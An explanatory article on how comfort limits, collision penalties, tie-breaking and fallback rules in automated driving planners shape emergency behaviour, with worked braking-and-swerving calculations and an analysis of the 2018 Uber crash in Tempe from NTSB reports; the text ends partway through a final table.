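# Emergent behaviour in autonomous vehicles: how rules for ordinary driving decide what happens in an emergency

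## How a driving system chooses a manoeuvre, and what counts as an unintended choice

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving a car. Engineers write most of its rules with ordinary traffic in mind. Some rules limit braking force to keep passengers comfortable, some keep the car in its lane, and some filter out false alarms from the sensors. These rules still apply when a collision is seconds away, and together they determine whether the car brakes, swerves or carries on, even if no engineer anticipated that emergency. Such behaviour is emergent because no single rule specifies it and it appears only when the rules, the sensors and the surroundings interact.

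### From sensors to steering

Most driving systems repeat a chain of steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data, which perception software turns into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner then picks the car's path and speed for that period, and a controller converts this plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The chain then runs again with new sensor data, so the car drives only the first short stretch of any plan.

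Errors early in the chain carry through to the end. Prediction can be quite crude. PDM-Closed, a well-known rule-based planner, assumes that every other road user will keep moving at its present speed. In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) combined PDM-Closed with a planner that had learned from data and tested the combination on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded traffic. The combined system had 16 at-fault collisions under the benchmark's rules. Le Large and colleagues attributed four of these to the constant-speed assumption and noise in perception.

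Many planners generate a batch of candidate paths and eliminate most of them. *RACP* (2024) describes the usual procedure. The planner first picks a range of end states, such as the same speed or a lower one, the same lane or the next, or a small shift within the lane, and draws a path to each. It discards paths that the car could not physically follow or that run into something. It then scores each remaining path with a cost function, a formula that adds up penalties, and the car takes the path with the lowest total. In FrenetiX, an open-source planner of this type, the typical penalties are for unacceptable risk, abrupt changes of speed or direction, and distance from the planned route, according to *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026).

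A planner can only choose a path that it has generated. PDM-Closed generates 15 candidates by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions (the lane's centreline and one metre to either side). None of them is a swerve into the next lane, even when that would be safe.

The scoring step also deserves a closer look, because it mixes safety with other aims. Mosaic gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1 (here the highest score wins):

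S = collision × drivable area × direction × progress gate × performance

If any of the first three factors is zero, the whole score is zero, so a path that leaves the road entirely scores zero however well it performs otherwise. Performance is a weighted average in which time to collision has a weight of 7, progress along the route 5 and comfort 2. Comfort therefore makes up a seventh of the performance score, which decides between paths that pass the safety factors equally.

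### When no candidate passes

When every candidate fails, the car is still moving and the planner has to output something, so designers add a fallback, usually braking. Mosaic's fallback is a straight-line stop at 8.0 m/s², and it is exempt from the safety check that the other candidates must pass. The exemption is sensible because a last resort that could be ruled out would leave the car with no command, but it also means that no software compares the stop with the paths it replaces. In the nuPlan tests, the fallback took over in 197 of 166,806 time steps, or 0.12%. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a runtime that puts a rule-based checker around an existing planner, first tries recovery manoeuvres such as reversing or passing around the obstacle, and in some cases stops the car when it finds none that the checker accepts.

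Other designs respond differently. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), a car with no feasible candidate follows the centreline of its route at the speed it had when the problem began. A separate radar-based limit can slow the car, and brakes fully if an obstacle gets too close. *SGTP* (2026), a planner for racing cars, takes the candidate with the smallest combined violation of its limits. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) sorts candidates into four levels of validity. When the top level is empty, it drops comfort and travel time from the cost function and minimises risk alone.

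In the same emergency, one of these planners could brake in a straight line, another could continue steadily along the route until the radar intervenes, another could scrape against something because its rules count that as the smallest violation, and another could swerve towards the lowest estimated risk. The fallback software is small and hardly ever runs, but it controls the vehicle in many of the situations where someone may get hurt.

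### Collisions that no system can avoid

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, argues that better sensors and software will not eliminate such moments, even for a car with complete knowledge of its surroundings and almost no reaction time. Goodall's example is a car waiting at a traffic light with other vehicles on all sides while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The car is not at fault and has nowhere to go. The roboticists Fraichard and Asama call this an inevitable collision state, a state from which every possible path ends in a collision.

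Braking distance often makes a collision unavoidable. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 50 km/h and 8 m/s², that is about 12 metres, plus the distance the car covers while sensing and computing. If a person steps out closer than that and there is no room to swerve, the car will hit them.

A planner can avoid many inevitable collision states by looking ahead, but only as far as it can predict what others will do. Goodall points out that drivers, pedestrians and animals do not always behave as a model predicts. Driving more slowly also helps, but it cannot eliminate the risk, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

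Many unavoidable collisions leave no choice of outcome. Writers on the subject call the others dilemmas. The word came in with the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the version most people know, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, review the objections to treating a car crash this way. One objection is that the thought experiment treats outcomes as certain, when on the road they are only more or less probable. Another is that many people settle a car's behaviour in advance, rather than one bystander deciding on the spot.

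A driving system is in a dilemma situation when every available manoeuvre harms or seriously endangers someone. In Goodall's example, a car is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car could drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. It could also try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus swings back but probably ends in a severe offset collision. The car's dilemma response is what it actually does.

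### Explicit and implicit responses

Every self-driving car on the road has a dilemma response, whether or not its makers have thought about one, because a moving car will always do something, even if it only stays in its lane at the same speed. According to Hübner and White, either the programming accounts for the crash explicitly, or the response is "implicitly determined by its overall driving control setup". Goodall adds that a human driver improvises in the last second, while the car applies logic that programmers wrote months or years before.

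"Choice" is too grand a word for braking when the car could physically do nothing else. But if the car had room to swerve and its planner never generated a swerve, whoever decided which candidate manoeuvres the planner would generate made the choice.

Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner with explicit principles for distributing risk. For each path, it computes the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm. Its cost function then weighs the average risk, the inequality between people's risks and the worst harm that anyone could suffer, and it gives less weight to the risk of road users who caused the danger. Anyone can read these principles and dispute them. Much is still implicit, however, because the harm estimates come from a statistical fit to American crash records, and the outcome also depends on which paths the planner samples and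 how heavily each principle counts.

An implicit response can still be intended. A team might rely on its ordinary braking rule, work out what that rule does in a dilemma, and accept the result. A response is unintended when it follows from rules written without that situation in mind.

### Three ways a response can be unintended

The simplest way for an unintended choice to arise is through a rule that somebody specified for another purpose. Both planners in Mosaic came with an emergency brake of 4.05 m/s², the same figure that nuPlan uses as its threshold for comfortable braking. Le Large and colleagues considered it appropriate for normal driving but conservative for a last resort. They raised it to 8.0 m/s², which shortens the stopping distance at 5 m/s from 3.1 metres to 1.6. They also let the emergency brake operate above 5 m/s, which it had not done before. At-fault collisions fell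 from 25 for each planner to 17 for one and 15 for the other. Because they made both changes together, the result does not show how many collisions were due to the comfort figure alone. Outside simulators, Uber had a rule against unnecessary hard braking when its test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

Mosaic's collision score is a less obvious case. The score is one minus the share of the car's own outline that the other object overlaps. Le Large and colleagues adopted a graded score so that the planner could distinguish between candidate paths more finely than by pass or fail. If the car covers 10 square metres and a pedestrian covers half a square metre, driving straight over the pedestrian cannot bring the score below 0.95, while a deep collision with another car can bring it far lower. The practical effect is limited, because a separate check rejects any path with a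 predicted at-fault collision in the next two seconds, so the score ranks only contacts further ahead. Still, the score penalises hitting a person less than hitting a car, which its stated purpose does not call for.

An unexamined interaction is harder to find, since each rule may be sensible alone. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, give the example of cruise control overriding an emergency brake command to keep pace with the car in front. They studied two industrial systems, each with four functions: cruise control, sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. The engineers had already written ways to resolve the conflicts they knew about. A search program then varied the starting positions and speeds of the cars and a pedestrian, the position of a traffic sign and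 the density of fog, to find simulated runs in which one function overrode another and the car broke a safety requirement. On average it found 5.9 undesired interactions in one system and 7.2 in the other, and the engineers confirmed that these were real faults they had not known of. The systems were early models, so the counts are weak evidence about finished cars, but they show that people who know a system well can miss several conflicts among only four functions, even when they are looking for them.

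In an unspecified case, no rule covers the situation, so an incidental detail of the code determines the choice. If a planner assigns exactly the same cost to swerving left and swerving right, for example, there may be no requirement that says how to break the tie. A typical minimum function returns the first of several equal entries, so the car goes left if the program generates the leftward paths first. Ties can be common. Mosaic's two planners scored equally in 52.6% of time steps, though presumably nearly all of these were in uneventful driving. Le Large and colleagues deliberately made the system prefer the learned planner in a tie, but a system without such a rule would choose by list order.

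The order in which software checks its rules can matter just as much. *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) describes one rule that activates cruise control when the car ahead is faster, and another that activates sign recognition when the car is over the limit near a sign. If the software checks the cruise-control rule first, the car can keep accelerating behind a faster car without the software ever checking the sign-recognition rule. An engineer who sets the order for a reason has specified which rule takes priority, perhaps wrongly, but nobody has specified it if the order only reflects when someone typed each rule.

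These categories overlap somewhat, and a single crash may involve more than one. One way to tell them apart is to ask what someone would have to change to make the car respond differently. For a borrowed rule, it is a number or condition in that rule. For an unexamined interaction, it is how the rules combine. For an unspecified case, it is the order of a few lines of code, which a programmer could change while still meeting every written requirement.

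### Learned planners and the rules around them

In some of the most advanced current systems, a neural network trained on driving data proposes the path, rather than rules written by people. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that produces the robotaxi's trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. Waymo (2026) calls this layer non-negotiable and rejects designs in which a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands. The checking layer is itself AI-based rather than a list of hand-written rules. NVIDIA sells a driving platform that pairs an end-to-end network with a second, safety-certified stack for perception and planning. The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car, has a "parallel classical safety stack" of this sort.

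Companies differ in how far they keep the two apart. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. He was talking about rivals, but benchmark results lend some support to keeping rules in the system. On nuPlan's test with reactive traffic, the learned planner FlowDrive scores 85.37 out of 100 by itself and 92.96 in a hybrid version with added guidance and a final selection step.

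In a system that combines a network with a checking layer, two different mechanisms can determine the response to a dilemma. While the checking layer accepts the network's proposals, the response depends on what the network learned, and no engineer can point to the line of code that produced it. This is closest to the unspecified case, except that the outcome depends on the training data instead of the order of the code. Once the checking layer rejects every proposal, the fallback determines the response, whether or not its designers had that situation in mind. In the simulated tests of *AutoAgent0*, most of the routes that the added layer rescued had previously ended in collisions, but in some cases the vehicle avoided a collision only to stop in the road.

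## A worked example: ordinary rules and a pedestrian 28 metres ahead

A crash in a full driving system is hard to trace to one rule, because the car's behaviour also depends on many thousands of lines of other code and often a neural network. This example uses an invented controller with few enough rules to work through by hand. Its numbers are round but plausible.

The car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into its lane 28 metres ahead. The driving system needs 0.3 seconds to detect the pedestrian and react, and can then brake at up to 7 m/s². Its planner can either brake in a straight line or hold the car's speed and move 2 metres sideways, just enough to miss the pedestrian. It chooses whichever manoeuvre avoids a collision, and brakes if neither does.

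### How a comfort limit removes the swerve

The car covers 6 metres during the delay. It then needs 20²/(2 × 7) = 28.6 metres to stop, which makes 34.6 metres in all, so braking cannot prevent the collision. It does take off a lot of speed. After 22 metres of braking, the car's speed is

√(20² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 9.6 m/s

and it hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h.

Swerving takes less room. A car that accelerates sideways at a constant rate a moves y metres sideways in √(2y/a) seconds. At 5 m/s², which good tyres can provide on a dry road, moving 2 metres sideways takes 0.89 seconds. The car travels 17.9 metres forward in that time, or 23.9 metres including the delay, so it is clear of the pedestrian with 4 metres to spare.

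Now suppose an engineer has limited sideways acceleration to 2 m/s² so that lane changes do not throw the passengers about. Moving the same 2 metres sideways now takes 1.41 seconds, and the car needs 34.3 metres in all. By the time it reached the pedestrian, it would have moved only 1.2 metres sideways, and it would hit them without having braked. The planner correctly rejects that path and brakes instead, and the car hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h.

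The comfort limit matters at other distances too. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needs 34.6 metres to stop and 34.3 metres to swerve comfortably, so swerving helps only if the pedestrian appears within the 30 centimetres between those distances. Below about 71 km/h, swerving never helps because braking takes less room. Without the limit, swerving would take less room than braking at any speed above 45 km/h. Because of the comfort limit, the car only brakes, although no rule forbids it to swerve.

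A real planner would repeat the calculation many times a second, but the comfortable swerve would still take too long. When the car starts to brake, it is 1.1 seconds from the pedestrian at its current speed. Half a second later it is 0.8 seconds away, and the swerve still takes 1.41 seconds.

The arithmetic does not cover what happens after the swerve. As the car passes the pedestrian, it is still moving sideways at more than 4 m/s. It travels about another 2 metres sideways while straightening up, so it needs an empty lane beside it. A planner required to have the car pointing straight ahead again before it reached the pedestrian would need 31.3 metres, so it would reject the swerve even without a comfort limit.

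The example also treats braking and steering as alternatives, although a car can do both at once by sharing its tyres' grip between them. Goodall notes that at highway speeds a combination is often more effective than braking alone. Here it would work even within the comfort limit. If the tyres can supply 7 m/s² in total and steering uses 2, about 6.7 remains for braking, because the two forces act at right angles. The car then reaches the pedestrian's position 1.46 seconds after the delay, having moved 2.1 metres sideways, and narrowly misses. The planner never considers this path because nobody put it on the list of candidates. Either a looser comfort limit or a longer list would have prevented the collision. Both the limit and the list look reasonable alone, so the collision comes from an unexamined interaction between them as well as from a rule borrowed from ordinary driving.

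### Comfort and lane limits in real software

Limits of this sort are easy to find in published code. Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects*, the manual for one part of an open-source driving system, gives default limits of 0.5 m/s² on sideways acceleration and 1.0 m/s³ on sideways jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The software computes the length of a sideways shift as

4 × ∛(l / 2j) × v

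for a shift of l metres at jerk j and speed v. A 2-metre shift at 20 m/s comes to 80 metres, and the car must first signal for at least a second, which adds another 20.

The Autoware module behind these figures handles stopped objects, mainly parked vehicles, so the figures don't describe how the car responds to a pedestrian who steps out. Other parts of the software handle moving objects. The module also never steers around a pedestrian or cyclist within 2 metres of a crosswalk, because the car is supposed to stop for them. Its default policy for slowing down, "best effort", keeps deceleration within comfort limits, and Autoware's developers acknowledge that the car may then fail to stop in front of the obstacle. The alternative policy ignores those limits, which can make the stop uncomfortable.

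A lane rule can remove a manoeuvre just as a comfort limit can. By default, the module may use the oncoming lane to get past an obstacle. Changing one line of a settings file restricts it to lanes in the car's own direction. Autoware's tuning guide shows that the car then stops behind the obstacle if those lanes have no room to pass. The module's developers also list a known limitation. If another vehicle approaches after the car has begun to move over, the module neither turns back nor adds a stop, and a human operator or some future module has to deal with it.

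### Whether the number of people counts

Suppose the engineers remove the example car's comfort limit so that its planner can consider the swerve. They also give the planner a cost function that assigns 1,000 to a collision and 50 to leaving the lane. This time two people are standing in the lane 28 metres ahead, and a third is standing beside the lane, where the swerve would take the car. The car will hit someone whichever path it takes.

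If the software adds a penalty of 1,000 for a collision regardless of how many people the car hits, the total is 1,000 for staying in the lane and 1,050 for swerving, so the car stays in its lane and hits two people. If the software adds 1,000 for each person hit, the total for staying rises to 2,000 while the total for swerving is still 1,050, so the car swerves and hits one person.

In the first result, both paths involve a collision, so the two 1,000s cancel out and the lane penalty decides the outcome, even if it is only 1. With a count, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000 to keep the car in its lane. The first result therefore doesn't reflect a judgement that lane-keeping is worth more than a life. A flag works well in everyday driving, where some path is nearly always free of collisions and the planner only has to identify which ones to discard. Whoever wrote the flag may never have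 thought about numbers of people.

The car can still hit the two people when the penalty counts each person. The constructed planner does not brake while it swerves, so the car would hit the one person at 72 km/h if it swerved and the two at 35 km/h if it stayed. If the penalty is 100 per person for each m/s of impact speed, the total penalty is 1,918 for staying and 2,050 for swerving, so the car stays and hits the two people. That may be the better outcome, since a pedestrian is far more likely to survive the slower impact.

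| Collision term | Cost of staying (hits two) | Cost of swerving (hits one) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no flag | 1,000 | 1,050 | Stays |
| 1,000 per person | 2,000 | 1,050 | Swerves |
| 100 per person per m/s | 1,918 | 2,050 | Stays |
| Yes/no flag, no lane penalty | 1,000 | 1,000 | Depends on order |

Goodall gives a more general form, in which the planner multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The car's choice then depends heavily on how the engineers measure severity. If they used repair and injury costs in dollars, the car would hit the cheaper of two vehicles, or a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without.

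The last row of the table is a tie. This could happen if, for instance, the engineers drop the lane penalty because the road has no marked lanes, leaving both paths with exactly 1,000 from the flag. The car then takes whichever path it evaluates first, hitting two people if that is the straight path and one if it is the swerve. A reviewer who read only the cost function would miss this, because the code that generates the paths sets their order. If the software evaluates paths in parallel and keeps the first of several equal results to arrive, the same car could hit different people in two runs of the same scenario.

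Exact ties become rarer as a cost function gains terms, but a very minor term can then determine which path the car takes. The swerving path is about 15 centimetres longer than the straight one. If the cost function adds 1 per metre to encourage direct routes, the swerving path's total rises by about 0.15 more than the straight path's, so if the two are otherwise tied, the car stays in its lane.

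Goodall recommends a separate safety metric for choosing between alternatives that would cause similar injuries, and a default to "brake and evade" where the rules conflict or don't cover the situation. A written tie-break is better than an accidental one because other people can examine it. But this default would not help here, since evading two people means hitting a third.

Published systems use several of these forms. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes reward functions, which are cost functions with the sign reversed, so a learning system tries to maximise the total. Some have a fixed, hand-set penalty for any collision, while in others the penalty grows with the damage or the car's speed at impact.

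The flag is still common. *PlanWAM* (2026) describes the score for NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving software. It is structured much like Mosaic's, except that an at-fault collision usually reduces the collision factor, and so the whole score, to zero. PDM-Closed scores its candidates similarly. According to *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), PDM-Closed's collision term is the minimum over all the objects around the car, so if hitting one person reduces the term to zero, hitting a second doesn't change it.

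When every path scores zero, a path that hits one person scores the same as a path that hits five. The car then uses its fallback, which in *CoPlanner* (2025) is an emergency braking command, so it brakes however many people are in front of it.

### A planner that treats a traffic rule like a wall

In the constructed example, a lane penalty of 50 decided who got hurt. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, studied a milder conflict of the same kind. Their planner minimises a sum of four terms:

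J = w₁ × length + w₂ × smoothness + w₃ × obstacle clearance + w₄ × traffic rules

They normally set w₄ so high that the planner treats areas forbidden by traffic rules much as it treats obstacles.

The planner is a modified version of one that Rahmani, Calvert and van Arem (2025) built to simulate traffic, described in *Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions*. In most of their path-search tests, they gave path length a weight of 1 and steering effort a weight of 5. The paths began to weave when they removed the steering penalty, so it is useful in normal driving. A separate module predicts collisions with other vehicles and responds only by stopping the car along its current path. Here too the car only brakes, in this case because its designers deliberately chose a simple strategy.

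Suryana and colleagues put the simulated car behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road, where overtaking meant briefly entering the oncoming lane. The baseline car trailed the cyclist without ever trying to overtake, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and reached its goal after 35 seconds. This behaviour resulted from the weight on traffic rules and the module that only brakes, although nobody had written a rule that a car should follow a cyclist all the way.

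The team then added a supervisor that scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 from three points of view. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the cyclist wants space and does not want a car close behind for long, and the driver wants to arrive. The cyclist's comfort score starts to fall once the car has been within 8 metres for 5 seconds, and the driver's starts to fall once the car has been within 12 metres of the cyclist for 10 seconds. If any score drops below 0.7, the planner searches again and can temporarily lower the penalty for entering forbidden areas. In the simulation, the driver's score fell below 0.7 at 11.5 seconds. The car then crossed into the oncoming lane, overtook, moved back and arrived after 18 seconds.

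This is good evidence that a single weight can determine a car's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that overtaking was the right decision. The team tested only one scenario. The trigger signals that the current plan is failing somebody, and the planner then chooses a new path, so the team acknowledge that the trigger does not itself resolve conflicts between values. They add that a threshold cannot capture judgements such as when it is safe to pass with oncoming traffic.

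The supervisor also equates metres with seconds in a way that presumably nobody intended. All its scores decay with the same constant, 0.2, so one metre over the centre line lowers the policymaker's score by the same proportion as one more second behind the cyclist lowers the driver's. Engineers can adjust the constants separately, but they would first have to notice this equivalence.

In a related paper, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana and Rahmani (2025) work on the missing step of choosing between paths. They score each candidate path against the reasons of everyone involved, using a balance term that discourages leaving anyone out and adjustable weights that somebody still has to set.

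One way to find out what the ordinary rules should be is to ask people who work on the problem. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from academia and 6 from industry, and sorted the considerations they raised into 13 categories. They also presented a case in which a car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the oncoming lane is empty.

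The experts consistently put safety first, but they would allow a limited breach of the traffic rule where strict compliance undermined something more important. A fixed, very high w₄ does not allow that flexibility. The team recruited a small sample through its own contacts and their referrals, so the results cannot show what the public would accept. They do suggest that few specialists would defend the baseline planner's priorities if someone wrote them out.

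Everyday cases like this matter for emergencies because the planner uses the same weights in both. If the cyclist fell in front of the baseline car, the planner would still penalise entering an empty oncoming lane about as heavily as hitting a wall.

### Whether real planners are too complex for this kind of example

This example has only two candidate paths and a couple of penalties, whereas real planners combine many terms, replan constantly and work with uncertain predictions. It therefore cannot predict what a particular car will do, or how often. But the extra complexity does not necessarily remove the mechanisms it shows. A hard limit deletes a path before the cost function scores it, so adding more terms cannot bring it back. And if a collision flag is the same for every path, it cancels out of the comparison however many other terms there are.

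Simple arithmetic has also exposed faults in published systems. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed 19 publications on cars that learn to drive by maximising a reward, and examined 10 of them in detail. For nine of the ten, the researchers could compare the scores of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crashing car higher.

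In an invented example, a function awards 1 point per metre and deducts 100 for a crash. A 1-kilometre trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 400 points, while a parked car earns none. For each of the nine functions, the researchers also calculated the crash rate below which driving scores better than staying parked. All nine rates were at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

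These were research systems, one of them for a racing game, and they are now several years old, so the more lasting lesson is probably how their designers chose the weights. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward function by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. This fixes problems in the scenarios the team tries, but leaves the effect of the weights unknown in all others, which can easily include emergencies. One of the functions penalised changing lanes, which, as the researchers point out, would discourage a car from moving away from pedestrians who were behaving unpredictably.

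Reading PDM-Closed's rules is not enough to tell what it would do in this example. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used it as the core of the system that won the 2023 nuPlan planning challenge. They explain that it doesn't change lanes because attempts often end in collisions while the car is between two lanes, which the benchmark penalises heavily. The planner brakes if even its best path leads to a predicted collision within two seconds. The car in this example would reach the pedestrian in 1.8 seconds even while braking, so PDM-Closed would brake too, unless one of its one-metre sideways shifts were enough to miss them.

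*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested the planner in rarer and harder situations. With jaywalkers, PDM-Closed did worse than the much simpler car-following model it builds on. The researchers point to its short horizon, because it evaluates possible speeds over only two seconds. But in one scenario PDM-Closed avoided a collision by steering around the pedestrians at high speed, presumably with one of those one-metre shifts.

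## Tempe, 2018: the rule against unnecessary hard braking

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Like the car in the constructed example, it was travelling at about 20 m/s and its software could brake at no more than 7 m/s². Uber had also programmed it to avoid hard braking that might be unnecessary.

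The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, wrote in its *Preliminary Report* that the whole self-driving system had been operating normally, with no faults or diagnostic messages. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the software's own records to reconstruct what it did.

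The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was driving itself around an 11-mile test loop. In the driver's seat was one operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and the speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). Herzberg was walking from the median towards the right-hand side of the road, at a place with no crosswalk.

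### From detection to impact

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 107 metres away. The car could have stopped in roughly 40 metres without exceeding its software's braking limits, but the software took another 4.4 seconds to determine that she was in the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
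| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
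| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The planner found an evasive manoeuvre 1.5 seconds before impact. The software had classified Herzberg as stationary, so the planned path went around her on the right, the direction she was walking. Three-tenths of a second later, that path no longer avoided her, and the software detected an emergency.

It then suppressed its braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after.

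The car did lose about 5 mph on the way, but that was because the planner was already slowing it for a right turn at the next junction. The NTSB could not tell whether the emergency slowdown had begun before the operator took over.

### How the software mispredicted her path

Uber's prediction software relied on each object's tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it, and on a goal that the software assigned according to the type of object. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane.

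When the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's tracking history. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, describes how the software treated Herzberg as a new object, with a position but no record of movement, each time her classification changed. The software therefore repeatedly discarded the record of her sideways motion, which was the best evidence that she was crossing.

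When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the assigned goal was wrong. The software labelled Herzberg a "vehicle" and later a "bicycle", and both times assigned her the goal of travelling with the traffic, so it predicted that she would continue up the left lane, alongside the car. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", which it treated as stationary and ignored unless it was directly in the car's path.

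Classifying Herzberg correctly as a pedestrian would have helped, though less than one might expect, because Uber's software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still use such a person's observed speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one, which the NTSB blames partly on the design's lack of any provision for jaywalkers. This explanation is a little puzzling, since a rule about goals doesn't explain why a classifier would fail to recognise a person. Elsewhere in the report, investigators treat classification as a separate problem that is hard for any driving system.

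These rules make some sense for ordinary traffic, where most vehicles follow their lanes and many pedestrians cross at crosswalks. But Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block. Uber trained its operators for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, but it had not prepared its prediction software for jaywalkers.

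### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision required deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take control. The software did not alert the operator when the second began.

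Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms. A developmental system will sometimes detect hazards that do not exist, and a car that brakes violently for each one is also dangerous. Uber's records give this worry some support. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, but the NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

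If the hazard was still there after one second, the software checked whether braking within its limits could prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

Under these definitions, the car would rarely have braked hard after the delay. The delay began only when the car already needed to brake harder than its limits allowed. A second later the car was closer, so if the obstacle was still in its path, the car needed to brake even harder. It could brake hard only if the obstacle had moved in the meantime or the software had revised its estimate. If the obstacle was real and stayed where it was, the car slowed gradually.

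This created a sharp threshold. Suppose the car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 43 mph and can't steer around it. It needs 39.5 metres to stop within its braking limits. If the software recognises the obstacle at 41 metres, there is no emergency, and the car brakes and stops. If the software recognises it at 39 metres, the car travels 19 metres without braking, then slows gently over the last 20. Unless the operator steps in, it hits the obstacle at close to its original speed. If it had braked within its limits from 39 metres, it would have hit the obstacle at about 6 mph.

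The NTSB accepted that a short suppression may be technically reasonable. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and found that this combination had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Accounts of the crash sometimes confuse the two systems. The UT Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, for instance, attributes the loss of Volvo's system to Uber's wish to avoid erratic behaviour. The preliminary report gives that explanation for disabling emergency manoeuvres by Uber's own software. Uber and Volvo said Volvo's system was switched off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the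 car's brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

### What braking could have achieved

A rough calculation shows how much the suppressed braking mattered. It is only illustrative, because it assumes that the brakes respond instantly and that Herzberg is standing at the point of impact. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 metres from that point. With constant braking at 7 m/s², its speed on reaching her would have been

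√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8.0 m/s

or about 18 mph.

But Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up. At the limit of 5 m/s³, the car would need 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and by then it would already have hit her. After t seconds of braking, its speed would be 19.3 − 2.5t² m/s and it would have travelled 19.3t − 5t³/6 metres. It would cover the 22 metres in 1.22 seconds and hit her at 15.6 m/s, or 35 mph. The car was already slowing at about 1.2 m/s² for its turn. If the braking built up from there, the impact speed would be about 31 mph.

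| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
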